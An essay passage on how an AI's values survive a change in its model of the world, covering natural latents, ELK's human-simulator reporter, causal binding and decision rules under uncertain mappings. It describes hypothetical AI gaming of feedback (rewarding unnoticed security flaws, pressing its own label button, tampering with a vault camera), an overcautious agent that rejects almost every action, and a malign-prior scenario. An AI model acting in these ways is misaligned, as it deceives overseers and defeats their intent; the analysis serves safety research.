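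Whether a latent is natural also depends on how the agents divide up the world. A batch of 500 rolls gives much better evidence of a die's bias than a single roll does. Suppose Alice and Bob divided the gas into the positions and the velocities of all its molecules. In an ideal gas, the temperature can't be inferred from the positions, so it would no longer be redundant. The theorem assumes that the agents have already agreed on a division. Agents with different models of physics may find this hard, because "the exact state of a chunk of gas" means one thing in a classical model and another in a quantum one. They could use thermometer readings instead, but then the guarantee would cover only what thermometers can show.

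### What if the agents only nearly agree?

Wentworth had already published a counterexample for agents whose predictions differ slightly, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In it, a channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output is a copy of the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

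The Kullback-Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's models is only about 50 bits, which is tiny beside a million-bit message. Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty because the input and output share no information in his model. Each latent meets the conditions in its own model to within a billionth of a bit, yet the two latents differ by a million bits.

Readers disagreed about how much this matters. In the discussion of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one argued that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds, and that two agents trained on similar data would probably not differ in this way. That seems fair, since odds of a quadrillion to one are a large difference of opinion. The same reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep two separate ontologies and weigh them against each other. Another doubted that concepts should always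 survive small updates, because abrupt shifts are sometimes to be expected. If so, the counterexample is a reasonable description of an ontological crisis, but the theorem gives no guarantee in one.

Wentworth suggested several repairs, including constructing latents by resampling the observables. In the example, this method produces latents that agree much better about what each of their values implies. The general bound he proved for the method gets worse as the number of variables grows, and he called it mediocre. A later result about resampling turned out to be wrong. Lorell (2025) credits Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood with finding the mistake, and proves a replacement that uses a different measure of error. The translation theorem doesn't depend on either result.

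The need for agreement is a problem because agents usually replace a model when it has predicted something badly. Wentworth and Lorell answer that Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. Newton's physics and Einstein's make nearly the same predictions about cannonballs, so a concept that is natural over the flights of cannonballs should carry over from one to the other. But this answer doesn't help when the old model was wrong about the valued thing itself, as when someone wired the scratch tester backwards.

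### Do "diamond" and "person" qualify?

The guarantee covers the concept of diamond fairly well, given enough tests. In the earlier example, a box holds diamond or glass with equal probability, and a scratch test is right 90% of the time. Let X₁ be a morning's tests and X₂ an afternoon's, with nobody touching the contents in between. Given the contents, the tests are independent, so mediation holds. With one test in each session, either result leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the contents. The theorem then allows an error of up to 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing because there is only one bit to learn. With nine tests in each session, the uncertainty falls to about 0.005 bits and the bound to about 0.01. Any new model that explains why the morning's results match the afternoon's must then distinguish diamond from glass.

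But it need not distinguish diamond from moissanite, which is also very hard. With only these observables, the concept that survives is closer to "hard stone". Adding a chemical test would fix this, and diamond is unusually easy to test because any fragment will do. If someone breaks a diamond in two, testing either half shows that the stone consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. The halves also share other properties, such as colour and impurities, so "diamond" alone doesn't mediate between them, but redundancy is enough, as with Carol's median.

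When the theorem applies, translation preserves the old concept along with its gaps. If the old tests covered only hardness and sparkle, a stone made of carbon-14 will count as diamond under the translated concept, whether or not the builders would want that.

"Person" is much harder. Some of what people value in one another is redundant: someone's kindness or sense of humour may show in both Monday's conversation and Tuesday's, so another agent that explained both conversations would need something equivalent. But Block's lookup table would produce the same typed conversations as Aunt Bertha. The two have the same natural latents over that text, so a value translated in this way would apply equally to both.

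Brain scans would provide better observables. If scans of two regions each revealed how the brain was organised, that organisation would survive translation, and the lookup table would no longer pass. But no scan can settle whether a person has to be biological, so the theorem doesn't apply to that question. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* raised the general problem that people often care about things that ordinary sensors fall far short of determining, and one of the authors agreed.

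Redundancy also excludes things that leave only one trace. A memory that shows up in only one of the two scans is not redundant, even though that scan reveals it perfectly, because Bob can explain everything the scans share without that memory. Much of what makes a particular person irreplaceable may also leave only one trace.

### Translating between an AI's features and a person's

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask what designers could learn about a person's values if a translation did exist. They assume the person judges events by a list of features. The value of a complete course of events is the sum, over the list, of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The AI has its own list, which is probably much longer.

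A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ (capital psi) that calculates the person's features from the AI's. If λ(ξ) is the person's list of true feature strengths for a course of events ξ, and λ̂(ξ) is the AI's, then for every ξ

Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ).

Suppose the person's list contains "carbon" and the AI's list contains carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14. The row of Ψ for carbon adds the three together. If the person values carbon at 1 per gram, the AI gets the same total by valuing each isotope at 1 per gram. In general, any way of valuing the person's features gives a way of valuing the AI's features.

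People judge what they believe happened, which may differ from what did happen. Lang and Forré therefore add a second requirement, belief-compatibility. For everything the person sees, Ψ must turn the AI's model of the person's beliefs into the person's actual beliefs, including any mistakes. If a jeweller mistakes moissanite for diamond, the translation must preserve that error. Otherwise the AI might conclude from the jeweller's delight that people like moissanite.

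If Ψ meets both requirements, designers don't need to know what it is. They can look for weights on the AI's own features that reproduce the person's ratings. Lang and Forré prove that such weights exist and that, if the rated examples are varied enough, any weights that fit will give the right value for every possible course of events. The examples are varied enough if the AI's true feature list for any course of events is a weighted sum of the lists in its model of the person's beliefs about the examples.

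To illustrate what happens without enough variety, they describe someone who rates examples of computer code. One example contains a security flaw, but the evaluator misses it and never notices one in the others. The ratings then contain no information about what the evaluator thinks of security flaws, so a system that rewards such flaws fits the feedback perfectly.

Adding one example in which the evaluator does notice a flaw solves the problem. For illustration, suppose valid code that looks safe gets 2 points and valid code with a visible flaw gets −3. A flaw must then be worth −5 points. Because the designers know what the evaluator believed, they can correct the score of the code whose flaw went unnoticed from 2 to −3.

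Lang and Forré's condition is less demanding than redundancy in one way, because it requires people to notice a feature only some of the time, while Wentworth and Lorell require each observable to reveal the latent. But Lang and Forré assume that a translation Ψ exists, and their paper is entirely theoretical. As evidence that Ψ might exist, they cite sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's activations linearly to features that people can interpret. This makes an approximate Ψ plausible for some features, but the theorem requires an exact Ψ for all the features a person cares about.

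Lang and Forré consider modelling the evaluator's mistakes the most speculative part of the proposal. They suggest telling a language model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They admit that a model told to imitate someone may change only its answers, and not the internal features to which the designers would attach the weights. In that case, the designers would treat the evaluator's ratings as judgements of what the AI knew, and the unnoticed security flaw would again appear to be worth 2 points.

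## What separates a faithful mapping from a convenient one?

A mapping between ontologies is faithful if the value still refers to what it was originally about. It is convenient if someone adopted it for a reason that is no evidence about the referent. A high score or a quick search can be such a reason. Even a perfect fit doesn't show that a mapping is faithful, just as a system that rewards unnoticed security flaws can fit an evaluator's ratings perfectly without valuing what the evaluator values. A mapping can be both faithful and convenient. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between the two perfectly fitting maps for the diamond-or-glass box and picks the correct one, its mapping is faithful, but the agent has no grounds for relying on it.

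A score is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful mappings are more likely to earn it than unfaithful ones. By Bayes's rule,

odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(score | faithful) / P(score | unfaithful).

For the box, both maps are certain to score a mismatch of 0, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Yet Sutter and colleagues observe that researchers using the standard search for alignment maps treat a good score as enough evidence that a network follows the procedure in question.

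### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

The same difficulty arises when people train a system to translate its own knowledge for them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. The model must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't have predicted the video. The designers therefore add a "reporter", which uses the model's internal variables to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on simple scenes where people can be confident of the answer.

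Two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the model's variables into human ones. For example, the model might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator checks the points until it finds the diamond, then reports which of these is true. The human simulator translates only the video and the actions, then predicts what a person who saw them would believe. The two agree on every scene that people judge correctly, so their training scores are identical. They disagree when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the designers most need an accurate answer.

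*Prizes for ELK proposals* raises the more general concern that a search for just any mapping from the AI's model to the human one may return the human simulator. This mapping is purely convenient, because it gets the observations right but its account of everything behind them is invented.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy of rewarding reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. Two possible worlds could produce identical videos, even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has taken it and hacked the camera in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answers for both worlds, while a direct translator can give different ones. The strategy would therefore help against human simulators, but not against the swapped map for the box, because that map also gives different answers for diamond and glass, only the wrong way round.

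A measurement that nobody was trying to improve can sometimes reveal a mismatch. When Smith and colleagues joined random noise to a digit classifier, they also estimated how many independent directions the activations occupied after the first layer of the classifier's half. This number differed between noise and activations from real networks, although both had joined successfully. Matching numbers would not rule out a mismatch, since two representations with the same number could still contain different information.

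### Tracing a concept to what caused its examples

A teacher who holds a strawberry up to a webcam wants the AI to learn about strawberries, but the AI receives only pixels. In Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, the intended lesson is that a certain nearby cause of the pixels is a strawberry. An AI that learned a concept of pixels instead could satisfy its goal with a photograph. Arbital's *Environmental goals* makes the same point about apricots, noting that a sufficiently advanced AI could put a screen in front of its camera, which would be easier than producing fruit.

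Causal binding attaches "diamond" to whatever caused the pictures of diamonds used to teach the agent. The designers keep the pictures and a rule that looks for their cause in the agent's current model and gives value to things of that kind. When the agent adopts a new model, it runs the rule again on the same pictures. It no longer needs the old model's theory of diamond, so mistakes in that theory do less harm. However, the rule only works if it can find causes in the model. A program that merely outputs the right pixels, like many of those AIXI considers, may contain nothing that anyone could identify as a diamond.

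In the diamond-or-glass box, causal binding can succeed where comparing the two models could not. Suppose a programmer puts a stone in the box at noon and tells the agent that it is diamond. Both materials sparkle, so the agent may be unable to tell whether the stone is a carbon lattice or a mass of silicon and oxygen. But it can count its own swaps. The box holds the same material as at noon after an even number of swaps, and the other material after an odd number. The agent can therefore keep diamond in the box without knowing what diamond is made of, which it would need to know only if it had to make diamond from raw materials.

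### Which cause did the teacher mean?

A labeled picture has many causes, and an AI trained on such pictures could learn to identify the wrong one. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, gives the example of a strawberry. A farm grows it, one person puts it on a pedestal, and a second person sees it, judges it to be a strawberry and presses a button to label it a positive example. The designers mean the strawberry itself, but the AI could equally well learn "things from strawberry farms", "things that make the second person think of strawberries" or "events that end with the button being pressed". After training, it might make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the second person, or a small robot that presses the button.

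Later links in the chain predict the labels better than the strawberry does, because they include people's mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Unlike any theory of strawberries, a theory of what presses the button can explain that label.

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 stones as diamond or not diamond by pressing buttons, mistakes moissanite for diamond ten times, and presses the wrong button for two other stones. The concept "diamond" agrees with 988 of the labels, "what the teacher takes for diamond" with 998, and "what gets the button pressed" with all 1,000. An agent that chose the concept that agreed with the most labels would choose "what gets the button pressed".

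Experiments would make this worse. If the agent wonders whether the label depends on the stone or on the button, it can press the button with no stone present, and the result will be evidence that the label depends on the button. The error may also appear late. An AI that understands stones but not people can't form the concept "what the teacher takes for diamond", so it may behave well until it learns some psychology.

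One remedy is to stop the concept from depending on anything that happens after the stone. Yudkowsky warns that a powerful learner might get around this by describing the stone in such detail that the description contains a hidden model of the teacher's reactions. Designers might prevent that by limiting the concept's complexity, or by keeping everything the AI learns about the teacher in a separate part of its model. Yudkowsky thinks machine learning researchers could probably make progress here, and proposes testing ideas on a toy problem in which the teacher makes regular mistakes and the AI can reach the button.

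To use causal binding, we therefore have to decide which link in the chain counts. We can't tell from the pictures, because every link helped to produce them.

### Christiano's worry about distant agents

An agent can't directly access the cause of its pictures, so in practice it has to bind its concept to what it believes the cause to be. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how this could go wrong and credits Paul Christiano with the observation. A distant superintelligence could run many simulations of an AI like ours. If our AI couldn't distinguish itself from the simulated ones, it might conclude that it was probably one of them. With a million simulated copies, and equal weight on each copy and the original, it would assign a probability of one in 1,000,001 to being the original. The most probable cause of its diamond pictures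 would then be something inside the distant computer, and the superintelligence could decide what that was.

The superintelligence doesn't have to send any signal. The harm comes from our AI's own reasoning about what distant minds would do. Arbital gives three conditions under which to expect the problem:

- The AI treats itself as part of the world when it reasons about what causes its sense data.
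- It expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens here, and to choose as if their choices could influence its predictions about them.
- Its beliefs about its surroundings can change what its goal refers to.

Causal binding meets the last condition by design. An agent with a settled goal might reasonably ignore the simulations, since it could do little about real diamonds from inside one. But an agent still working out what "diamond" refers to can't reason this way, because the simulator influences what the word means.

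Arbital recommends that most AIs not think about distant superintelligences at all. Christiano replied that it seemed futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that people can imagine, and was more optimistic about ordinary safeguards. He argued that operators can correct a few mistakes caused by such beliefs, provided that no small number of mistakes can do serious damage. An AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation could make tens of thousands of mistakes, but Christiano would regard that as a failure to learn, since it should have noticed the pattern by the hundredth wrong prediction. Another participant objected that the belief might not be a mistake, because the superintelligence might really run the million copies if simulating an early AI takes little compute.

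(Christiano also declined to have the problem named after him, saying that others had seen it earlier. Rolf Nelson had suggested using simulations in this way for a good purpose, to let a friendly AI influence an unfriendly one.)

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes a related argument about agents that, like AIXI, consider all programs and favour the simple ones. Some short programs simulate whole universes, which may contain beings with preferences. Those beings would have a reason to alter their own simulations to change the agent's predictions. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that nobody can compute this ideal way of weighing programs, so beings inside the programs can't use it or simulate anyone who does, at least in the strict sense. A real agent would use an approximation, though, and the beings might be able to simulate that.

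The scenario is speculative, and Christiano did not think it was the place to focus. But it exposes a weakness that doesn't depend on superintelligences. If an agent ties its goal to whatever cause it considers most probable, anyone who changes its belief about the cause also changes its goal. A skilled forger of teaching records might be able to do this.

### What would one have valued all along?

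Yudkowsky also wrote Arbital's article on rescuing the utility function, the source of the caloric example. The term "rescuing" plays on "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still predict the old observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise. Yudkowsky argues that, likewise, anyone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning that heat is disordered motion.

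Yudkowsky calls this principle normative, meaning that it recommends how to respond to a discovery and doesn't describe what was discovered. Physicists have shown only that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the world, not that "there is really no such thing as heat." Despairing over their finding requires the further premise that only basic heat is worth having. No experiment could establish that premise, or the opposite one Yudkowsky advocates, that one should feel about the motion as one felt about warmth.

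The despair can feel like a discovery because people's feelings attach to a built-in picture of the world, so imagining tiny balls bouncing around gives no sense of warmth, however fast they go. Nobody grieves on learning that a sock is only threads, because anyone can see that the threads are the sock. Heat is nearly as clear, since one can picture fast molecules shaking a block of ice apart. Yudkowsky thinks the same rule should apply to minds and brains, where nobody can yet picture the connection. The default is riskier there. We can check that the motion of molecules does everything heat did, but an agent that had to find happiness among patterns of neurons could rescue the wrong pattern and have no similar check to reveal the mistake.

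To find out what a good rescue would look like, Yudkowsky suggests asking what you would value if you had grown up knowing the true theory and nobody had ever told you it was a reason for despair. A person who had always known that heat was motion would presumably still like warm rooms and would see nothing to rescue.

The condition that nobody suggests despair favours the answer Yudkowsky wants. Someone who thinks despair is justified could reply that the person in the test has never heard the argument for it. The test also assumes that a person who grew up with the true theory can decide for one who didn't. A devout believer may see no reason to be guided by what they would have wanted if they had grown up without believing in God.

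An artificial agent has no childhood, but its designers could give the new ontology to an untrained copy, teach it from the same examples and see what concept it forms. They would still face the difficulty of choosing among causes. Programmers who wrote the utility function by hand would have to ask what they would have written if they had known about nuclei. Most would probably have counted six protons and ignored the neutrons, as chemists did.

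Yudkowsky leaves open how much of a person's explicit moral thinking to carry over. One could preserve every theory that carries over without an enormous stretch, distrust those that came from fragile reasoning, or keep only the feelings people had before they had theories. One reason he gives for starting again from feelings is that most people's explicit moral theories may be incoherent or evil. A reason against it is that babies aren't born believing that all thinking beings should have rights. Christian theology helped to create the movement against slavery, and Yudkowsky regards some of the beliefs involved, such as that God created all souls equal, as factually mistaken. An agent that discarded every conclusion with a mistake in its history might therefore discard the conclusion that slavery is wrong.

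The article also considers letting one person look at the outcome of each rule and reject any that horrified them. Yudkowsky objects that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which people thought little of a glorious death in battle.

### Asking what the old thing was for

Arbital introduces extrapolated volition, meaning what someone would want if they knew all the facts, with an example about orange juice. If someone asks you for orange juice and you know there is none in the refrigerator, whether you should bring lemonade depends on why they asked. Lemonade will do if they are thirsty, but not if they are baking an orange cake. The test of reasons applies this to mappings. We find out what people valued about the old thing and check that the new referent has it.

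Manufacturers want diamond for cutting tools because it is hard, so they could accept any stone that cuts as well, but a jeweller who promises customers a diamond could not. In the case of the diamond that slowly turns into graphite, the builders' reasons may even make the look-alike acceptable. We called it a stand-in on the assumption that they wanted diamond itself. If they wanted a stone that would last for ever, and chose diamond because they wrongly believed it would, they should be glad to get the look-alike.

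The test also gives the same results as Arbital for caloric and private property. Electricity as such doesn't keep anyone warm, and rewarding effort makes just as much sense when property is made of atoms.

But some things are valued for no further reason. Someone may want money for a house, a house for their family's comfort, and their family's comfort for its own sake. The test can't be applied beyond that point, and continuing to ask can do harm because people will usually produce an answer. A parent asked what they love about their daughter might mention her humour and stubbornness, but would not accept a funnier, more stubborn child as a replacement. Causal origin works better here because it identifies the child the parent has actually raised.

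The reasons behind values also need translating. "Hard" can be tied to a scratch test, but if the reason for helping someone is that they are suffering, the agent still has to find suffering in its new model. An agent that stores only a utility for each state has no record of reasons, so its builders would have to write them down before forgetting them.

### Seven tests on five cases

The table compares these three tests with the four that use structure or similarity. Each column has a mapping that most people would call wrong:

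- the swapped map for the box, before the scratch test
- the map that prefers the look-alike to the decaying diamond, when the builders wanted diamond
- the map from caloric to electricity
- Putnam's labels, which put a rock in pain
- the stitch that makes a classifier read random noise as digits

The entries show whether each test rules the wrong mapping out.

| Test | Glass in the box | Decaying diamond | Caloric | Rock | Noise |
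|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural fit | no | no | depends | no | no |
| Simplicity of the map | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Response to interventions | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Naturalness | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Causal origin | yes | yes | yes | depends | yes |
| Hindsight | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reasons | depends | depends | yes | yes | yes |

Structural fit rules out electricity as the translation of caloric only if we give more weight to what caloric did than to its being a fluid. Naturalness might even favour electricity, because charge is a fundamental property and heat is not. Testing an intervention does rule it out, because adding caloric was supposed to melt ice, and giving ice an electric charge doesn't melt it.

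Interventions also rule out the rock, because a painkiller has no effect on it, although Chalmers had to add further conditions to exclude more elaborate rocks. Simplicity rules it out if the labels are for anything as complex as a human mind, because Aaronson's argument suggests that assigning them would require carrying out the mind's computation. Neither test rules out the noise, because the stitch is a simple linear map and replacing one cluster of noise with another changes the answer as the stitch predicts. A stricter intervention would change the original picture and follow the effect through both halves, as Athanasiadis and colleagues do with their generated images, but the noise never came from a picture.

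The top four tests all fail on the glass and on the decaying diamond, so running all four would make an agent no safer in those cases than running one. The failure on the glass is unavoidable because the box's symmetry makes the two maps tie on any test of structure. With the decaying diamond, the old model wrongly represents diamond as lasting for ever, which favours the look-alike, and neither simplicity nor naturalness gives any reason to overrule this.

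Causal origin rules out both if the agent has reliable records and the teacher used real diamonds. It doesn't clearly settle the case of the rock. People learned the word "pain" from injuries to themselves and others, not from rocks, but they didn't learn it from octopuses or simulated brains either. The examples establish where the concept starts, but someone still has to judge which new things are of the same kind.

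The hindsight test is right about all five mappings in the table, but this is weaker evidence for the test than it seems. The test relies on the judgement of people who know all the facts, and we call these mappings wrong because of the same kind of judgement. When informed people disagree, as they do about simulated brains, the test gives no single answer. It is also the hardest test to turn into a program.

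A test also needs to accept the right mappings, since one that rejected every mapping would get "yes" in every column. Naturalness might reject handwritten digits as well as noise, because the digits are human conventions. The intervention test would reject real diamond in the decaying case, because the diamond doesn't last as the old model predicts. Causal origin has the opposite fault, because it nearly always accepts something. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, it may map ghosts to the draughts and bad light that caused reported sightings, which can't be happy. Structural fit does better with ghosts if it has a threshold, because nothing in a modern model is close to what ghosts were supposed to be.

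### Is faithfulness a fact or a choice?

Much of the difference between a faithful mapping and a convenient one is a matter of fact, such as which stone the programmer put in the box at noon, whether a painkiller changes what a rock does, or whether a picture of a digit produced a set of activations. An agent can be wrong about these things and later find out. Such facts are enough to reject the noise and, given a teaching record, the swapped map.

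Facts about heat are not enough to make anyone want it. If Yudkowsky is right that the default is normative, even the easiest rescue relies on a value judgement, though one that nearly everybody shares. Yudkowsky's own approach comes close to treating the right mapping as a fact to discover, namely what a person would want if they knew everything relevant and had thought it through. But the result may depend on whether the process includes the person's explicit theories or only their earlier feelings. Yudkowsky finds each rule consistent on its own terms, so choosing between them requires another judgement about what is worth keeping.

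The argument for rescuing values is also circular in a way, because "we should rescue our values" uses a "should" that can't be found among the particles either. Yudkowsky admits this, and replies that people have to start from the confused sense of "should" they already have. From there, a person can form a clearer idea of what they ought to do and still conclude that they should rescue their values. But people who drop a value can be just as consistent, so the argument can reassure only those who already want to keep theirs.

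The balance between fact and choice varies by concept. The builders of the diamond agent can check what was in the box when they taught it the word, but not whether they meant carbon-13 to count, because they had no opinion about isotopes before they knew isotopes existed. They can form one now, perhaps for good reasons, but it will be a new decision about what to value.

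## What should an agent do when several mappings fit?

A diamond agent still has to choose what to make while its builders decide whether carbon-13 counts. It could treat the open question like any other uncertainty and maximise expected value, as it would with de Blanc's translated utility function. That rule made the earlier agent fill its boxes with moissanite when it assigned a 50% probability to moissanite being diamond. A much lower probability can have the same effect if the substitute is easy enough to make.

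### Why averaging favours cheap stand-ins

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100, a diamond costs 100, and a piece of glass costs 1. The agent gives 98% credence to a mapping on which each diamond is worth 1 and glass is worth nothing, and 2% to a mapping on which each piece of glass is worth 1 and diamonds are worth nothing. One diamond then has an expected value of 0.98, while 100 pieces of glass have an expected value of 0.02 × 100 = 2. The agent buys the glass, even though it is 98% confident that glass is worthless.

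In general, if q is the agent's credence in the stand-in's mapping, the stand-in wins when

q / (1 − q) × (cost of the original / cost of the stand-in) > 1.

Here the left side is 2/98 × 100, or about 2.04. The agent would buy the diamond only if its credence in glass fell below 1/101, just under 1%. If a stand-in cost a millionth as much as a diamond, the agent would choose it even at a credence of one in a million. An agent that considers many possible stand-ins is therefore likely to find one cheap enough to choose over the diamond.

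Averaging is sometimes reasonable. If there were really a 2% chance that the builders meant glass, and each piece would then matter to them as much as a diamond would if they meant diamonds, 100 pieces of glass would be a reasonable gamble. But the 2% may reflect only the agent's reluctance to rule anything out, and the two mappings have no common unit. We could rescale them so that the best outcome the agent can afford scores 1 under each. The 100 pieces of glass then have an expected value of only 0.02, so the agent buys the diamond. The drawback is that the value of a piece of glass now depends on the agent's budget, and doubling the budget halves it.

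### Other rules on the same budget

The table shows what an agent would buy under each of five rules, assuming for now that stones come in any size and that price is proportional to size. Each mapping counts only one material, so the amount of that material is also the score under that mapping.

| Rule | Diamond | Glass | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximise expected value | 0 | 100 | 2.00 |
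| follow the most probable mapping | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| make the worst score as high as possible | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| make the largest regret as small as possible | 0.01 | 99.01 | 1.99 |
| divide the budget in proportion to credence | 0.98 | 2 | 1.00 |

If an agent follows only the most probable mapping, unlikely mappings can't determine its decisions, but it also ignores an alternative with 49% probability. The result can depend on how finely the agent divides the candidates. Suppose it assigns 40% to glass, 35% to diamond of any isotope and 25% to diamond made only of carbon-12. Glass is the most probable single mapping, although the agent is 60% sure that the builders meant some kind of diamond.

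Maximising the worst score guarantees the builders something whichever mapping is right. But it ignores how likely the agent thinks each mapping is, so the agent would buy the same stones even if it gave the glass mapping a one-in-a-billion chance. If diamonds come only in whole stones, the agent can't afford both materials. Every purchase then scores 0 under one mapping or the other, and the rule ranks them all equal to buying nothing.

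The rule works much better when the candidates overlap. A diamond of pure carbon-12 counts in full whether or not the builders meant to include heavier isotopes. Arbital gives a similar example in its discussion of how an AI could learn cautious concepts. If someone gives 3, 5, 13 and 19 as examples of a concept, the concept might be "odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19" or "primes from 3 to 19". An agent asked for another example can safely offer 7, which fits all three, but 21 fits only the first.

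Regret is the shortfall from the best score available under a mapping. Buying a diamond forgoes 100 points if the glass mapping is right, while buying glass forgoes only 1 point if the diamond mapping is right. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours glass almost as strongly as averaging does, and it would favour glass whatever credence the agent gave each mapping.

However, regret has worked well on a related problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) trained simulated mice to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that went to the corner and ignored the cheese would still do well on average. Standard training produced mice like this unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Regret-based training, which makes more use of the mazes where the mouse falls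 furthest short of the best possible score, produced mice that went to the cheese even when only 1% of the mazes had it elsewhere.

But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a reliable signal rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese. Their method compares mazes under one known goal, while the diamond agent has to compare possible goals. Their approach could help the agent only if someone who can recognise diamond scored its choices in cases where seeking diamond and seeking glass require different actions.

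Dividing the budget limits how much the agent spends on an unlikely mapping. This works tolerably well with a budget of 10,000, which buys 98 diamonds and 200 pieces of glass. With a budget of 100 and whole stones only, the agent sets aside 98 for diamond, which isn't enough to buy one, and ends up with two pieces of glass. Some choices can't be divided at any budget. In an example from *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), the best plan under a utilitarian theory is to steal insulin, while the best under an absolute theory is to wait, and the agent can't do part of each. In the paper, stakeholders can rank one theory above another, but if they rank the two equally, the planner needs another rule to choose.

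### How much caution is too much?

An agent could use the less likely mappings only to veto actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a separate system that considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of them. The system can block the action if that probability is too high. With the simulated brains, such a system might stop an agent from deleting them or replacing people with them, which would avoid the worst error on either view of what a person is.

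Whether the agent can still do anything depends on which interpretations get a veto. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, so the cautious course is to heed whichever member predicts the most harm. To exclude far-fetched theories, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. The glass mapping, with a probability of 2%, would stay only if α were 0.02 or less.

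They prove that the true theory stays on the committee at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times that theory's initial probability. If the true mapping started at 2% and the designers wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. A committee that inclusive will also contain many wrong theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers that explodes if a payout is too large. When α was close to 1, the agent considered little beyond its most probable theory, rarely rejected a lever and often died. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every lever, so it rarely died but earned little. With values in between, it did about as well as an agent that averaged the predictions of harm over all theories.

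Averaging is less dangerous here than in the budget example because a probability of harm can't exceed 1. A theory with 2% credence can add at most 0.02 to the average, whereas the glass mapping could add 0.02 for every piece of glass.

Caution also helps when ordinary data can't distinguish between two theories. "Harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same observations as long as the records are accurate, much as "diamond" and "what the teacher takes for diamond" do. With a small enough α, both theories will probably stay on the committee. If tampering with the records counts as harmful under the first theory, the agent can avoid tampering before it has ever happened. But some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit what the agent gives up by obeying them.

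Doing nothing can also cause harm. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes abstaining, which may pass the decision to a person, from taking a "safe" action, whose result is guaranteed in every state that fits the observations. To get that guarantee, the agent gives up the best possible result. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) design a system that withholds an answer only if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with staying silent. This comparison is better than treating silence as harmless, but it requires a good estimate of what would happen if the system said nothing.

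### Asking the people whose values they are

If the diamond agent could get a truthful answer about which mapping was right before spending anything, it would buy one diamond with probability 0.98 and 100 pieces of glass with probability 0.02, for an expected value of 2.98. That is 0.98 more than it expects from buying glass without asking. An agent that averages over the mappings should therefore ask whenever asking reduces the value it gets by less than 0.98, and it will then nearly always buy the diamond. If the reduction is larger, it buys glass without asking.

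*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to assistants based on language models. The system lists possible meanings of a request, simulates how the user would answer a question under each, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. On a test of planning household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a system trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than always asking. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they reasoned for longer.

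A language model simulated the users in these tests, and the system could consider only meanings it had generated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that asking first often brings no benefit when users can easily correct a mistake afterwards. An agent that has replaced its model of the world may not be corrected, because its owners may be unable to tell moissanite from diamond.

Agents can also learn to judge better when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents programming and database tasks with missing or unclear requirements that they discover only as they work. Most earlier benchmarks couldn't distinguish an agent that asked from one that guessed correctly. Rewarding agents for asking relevant questions improved both their questions and their success at the tasks.

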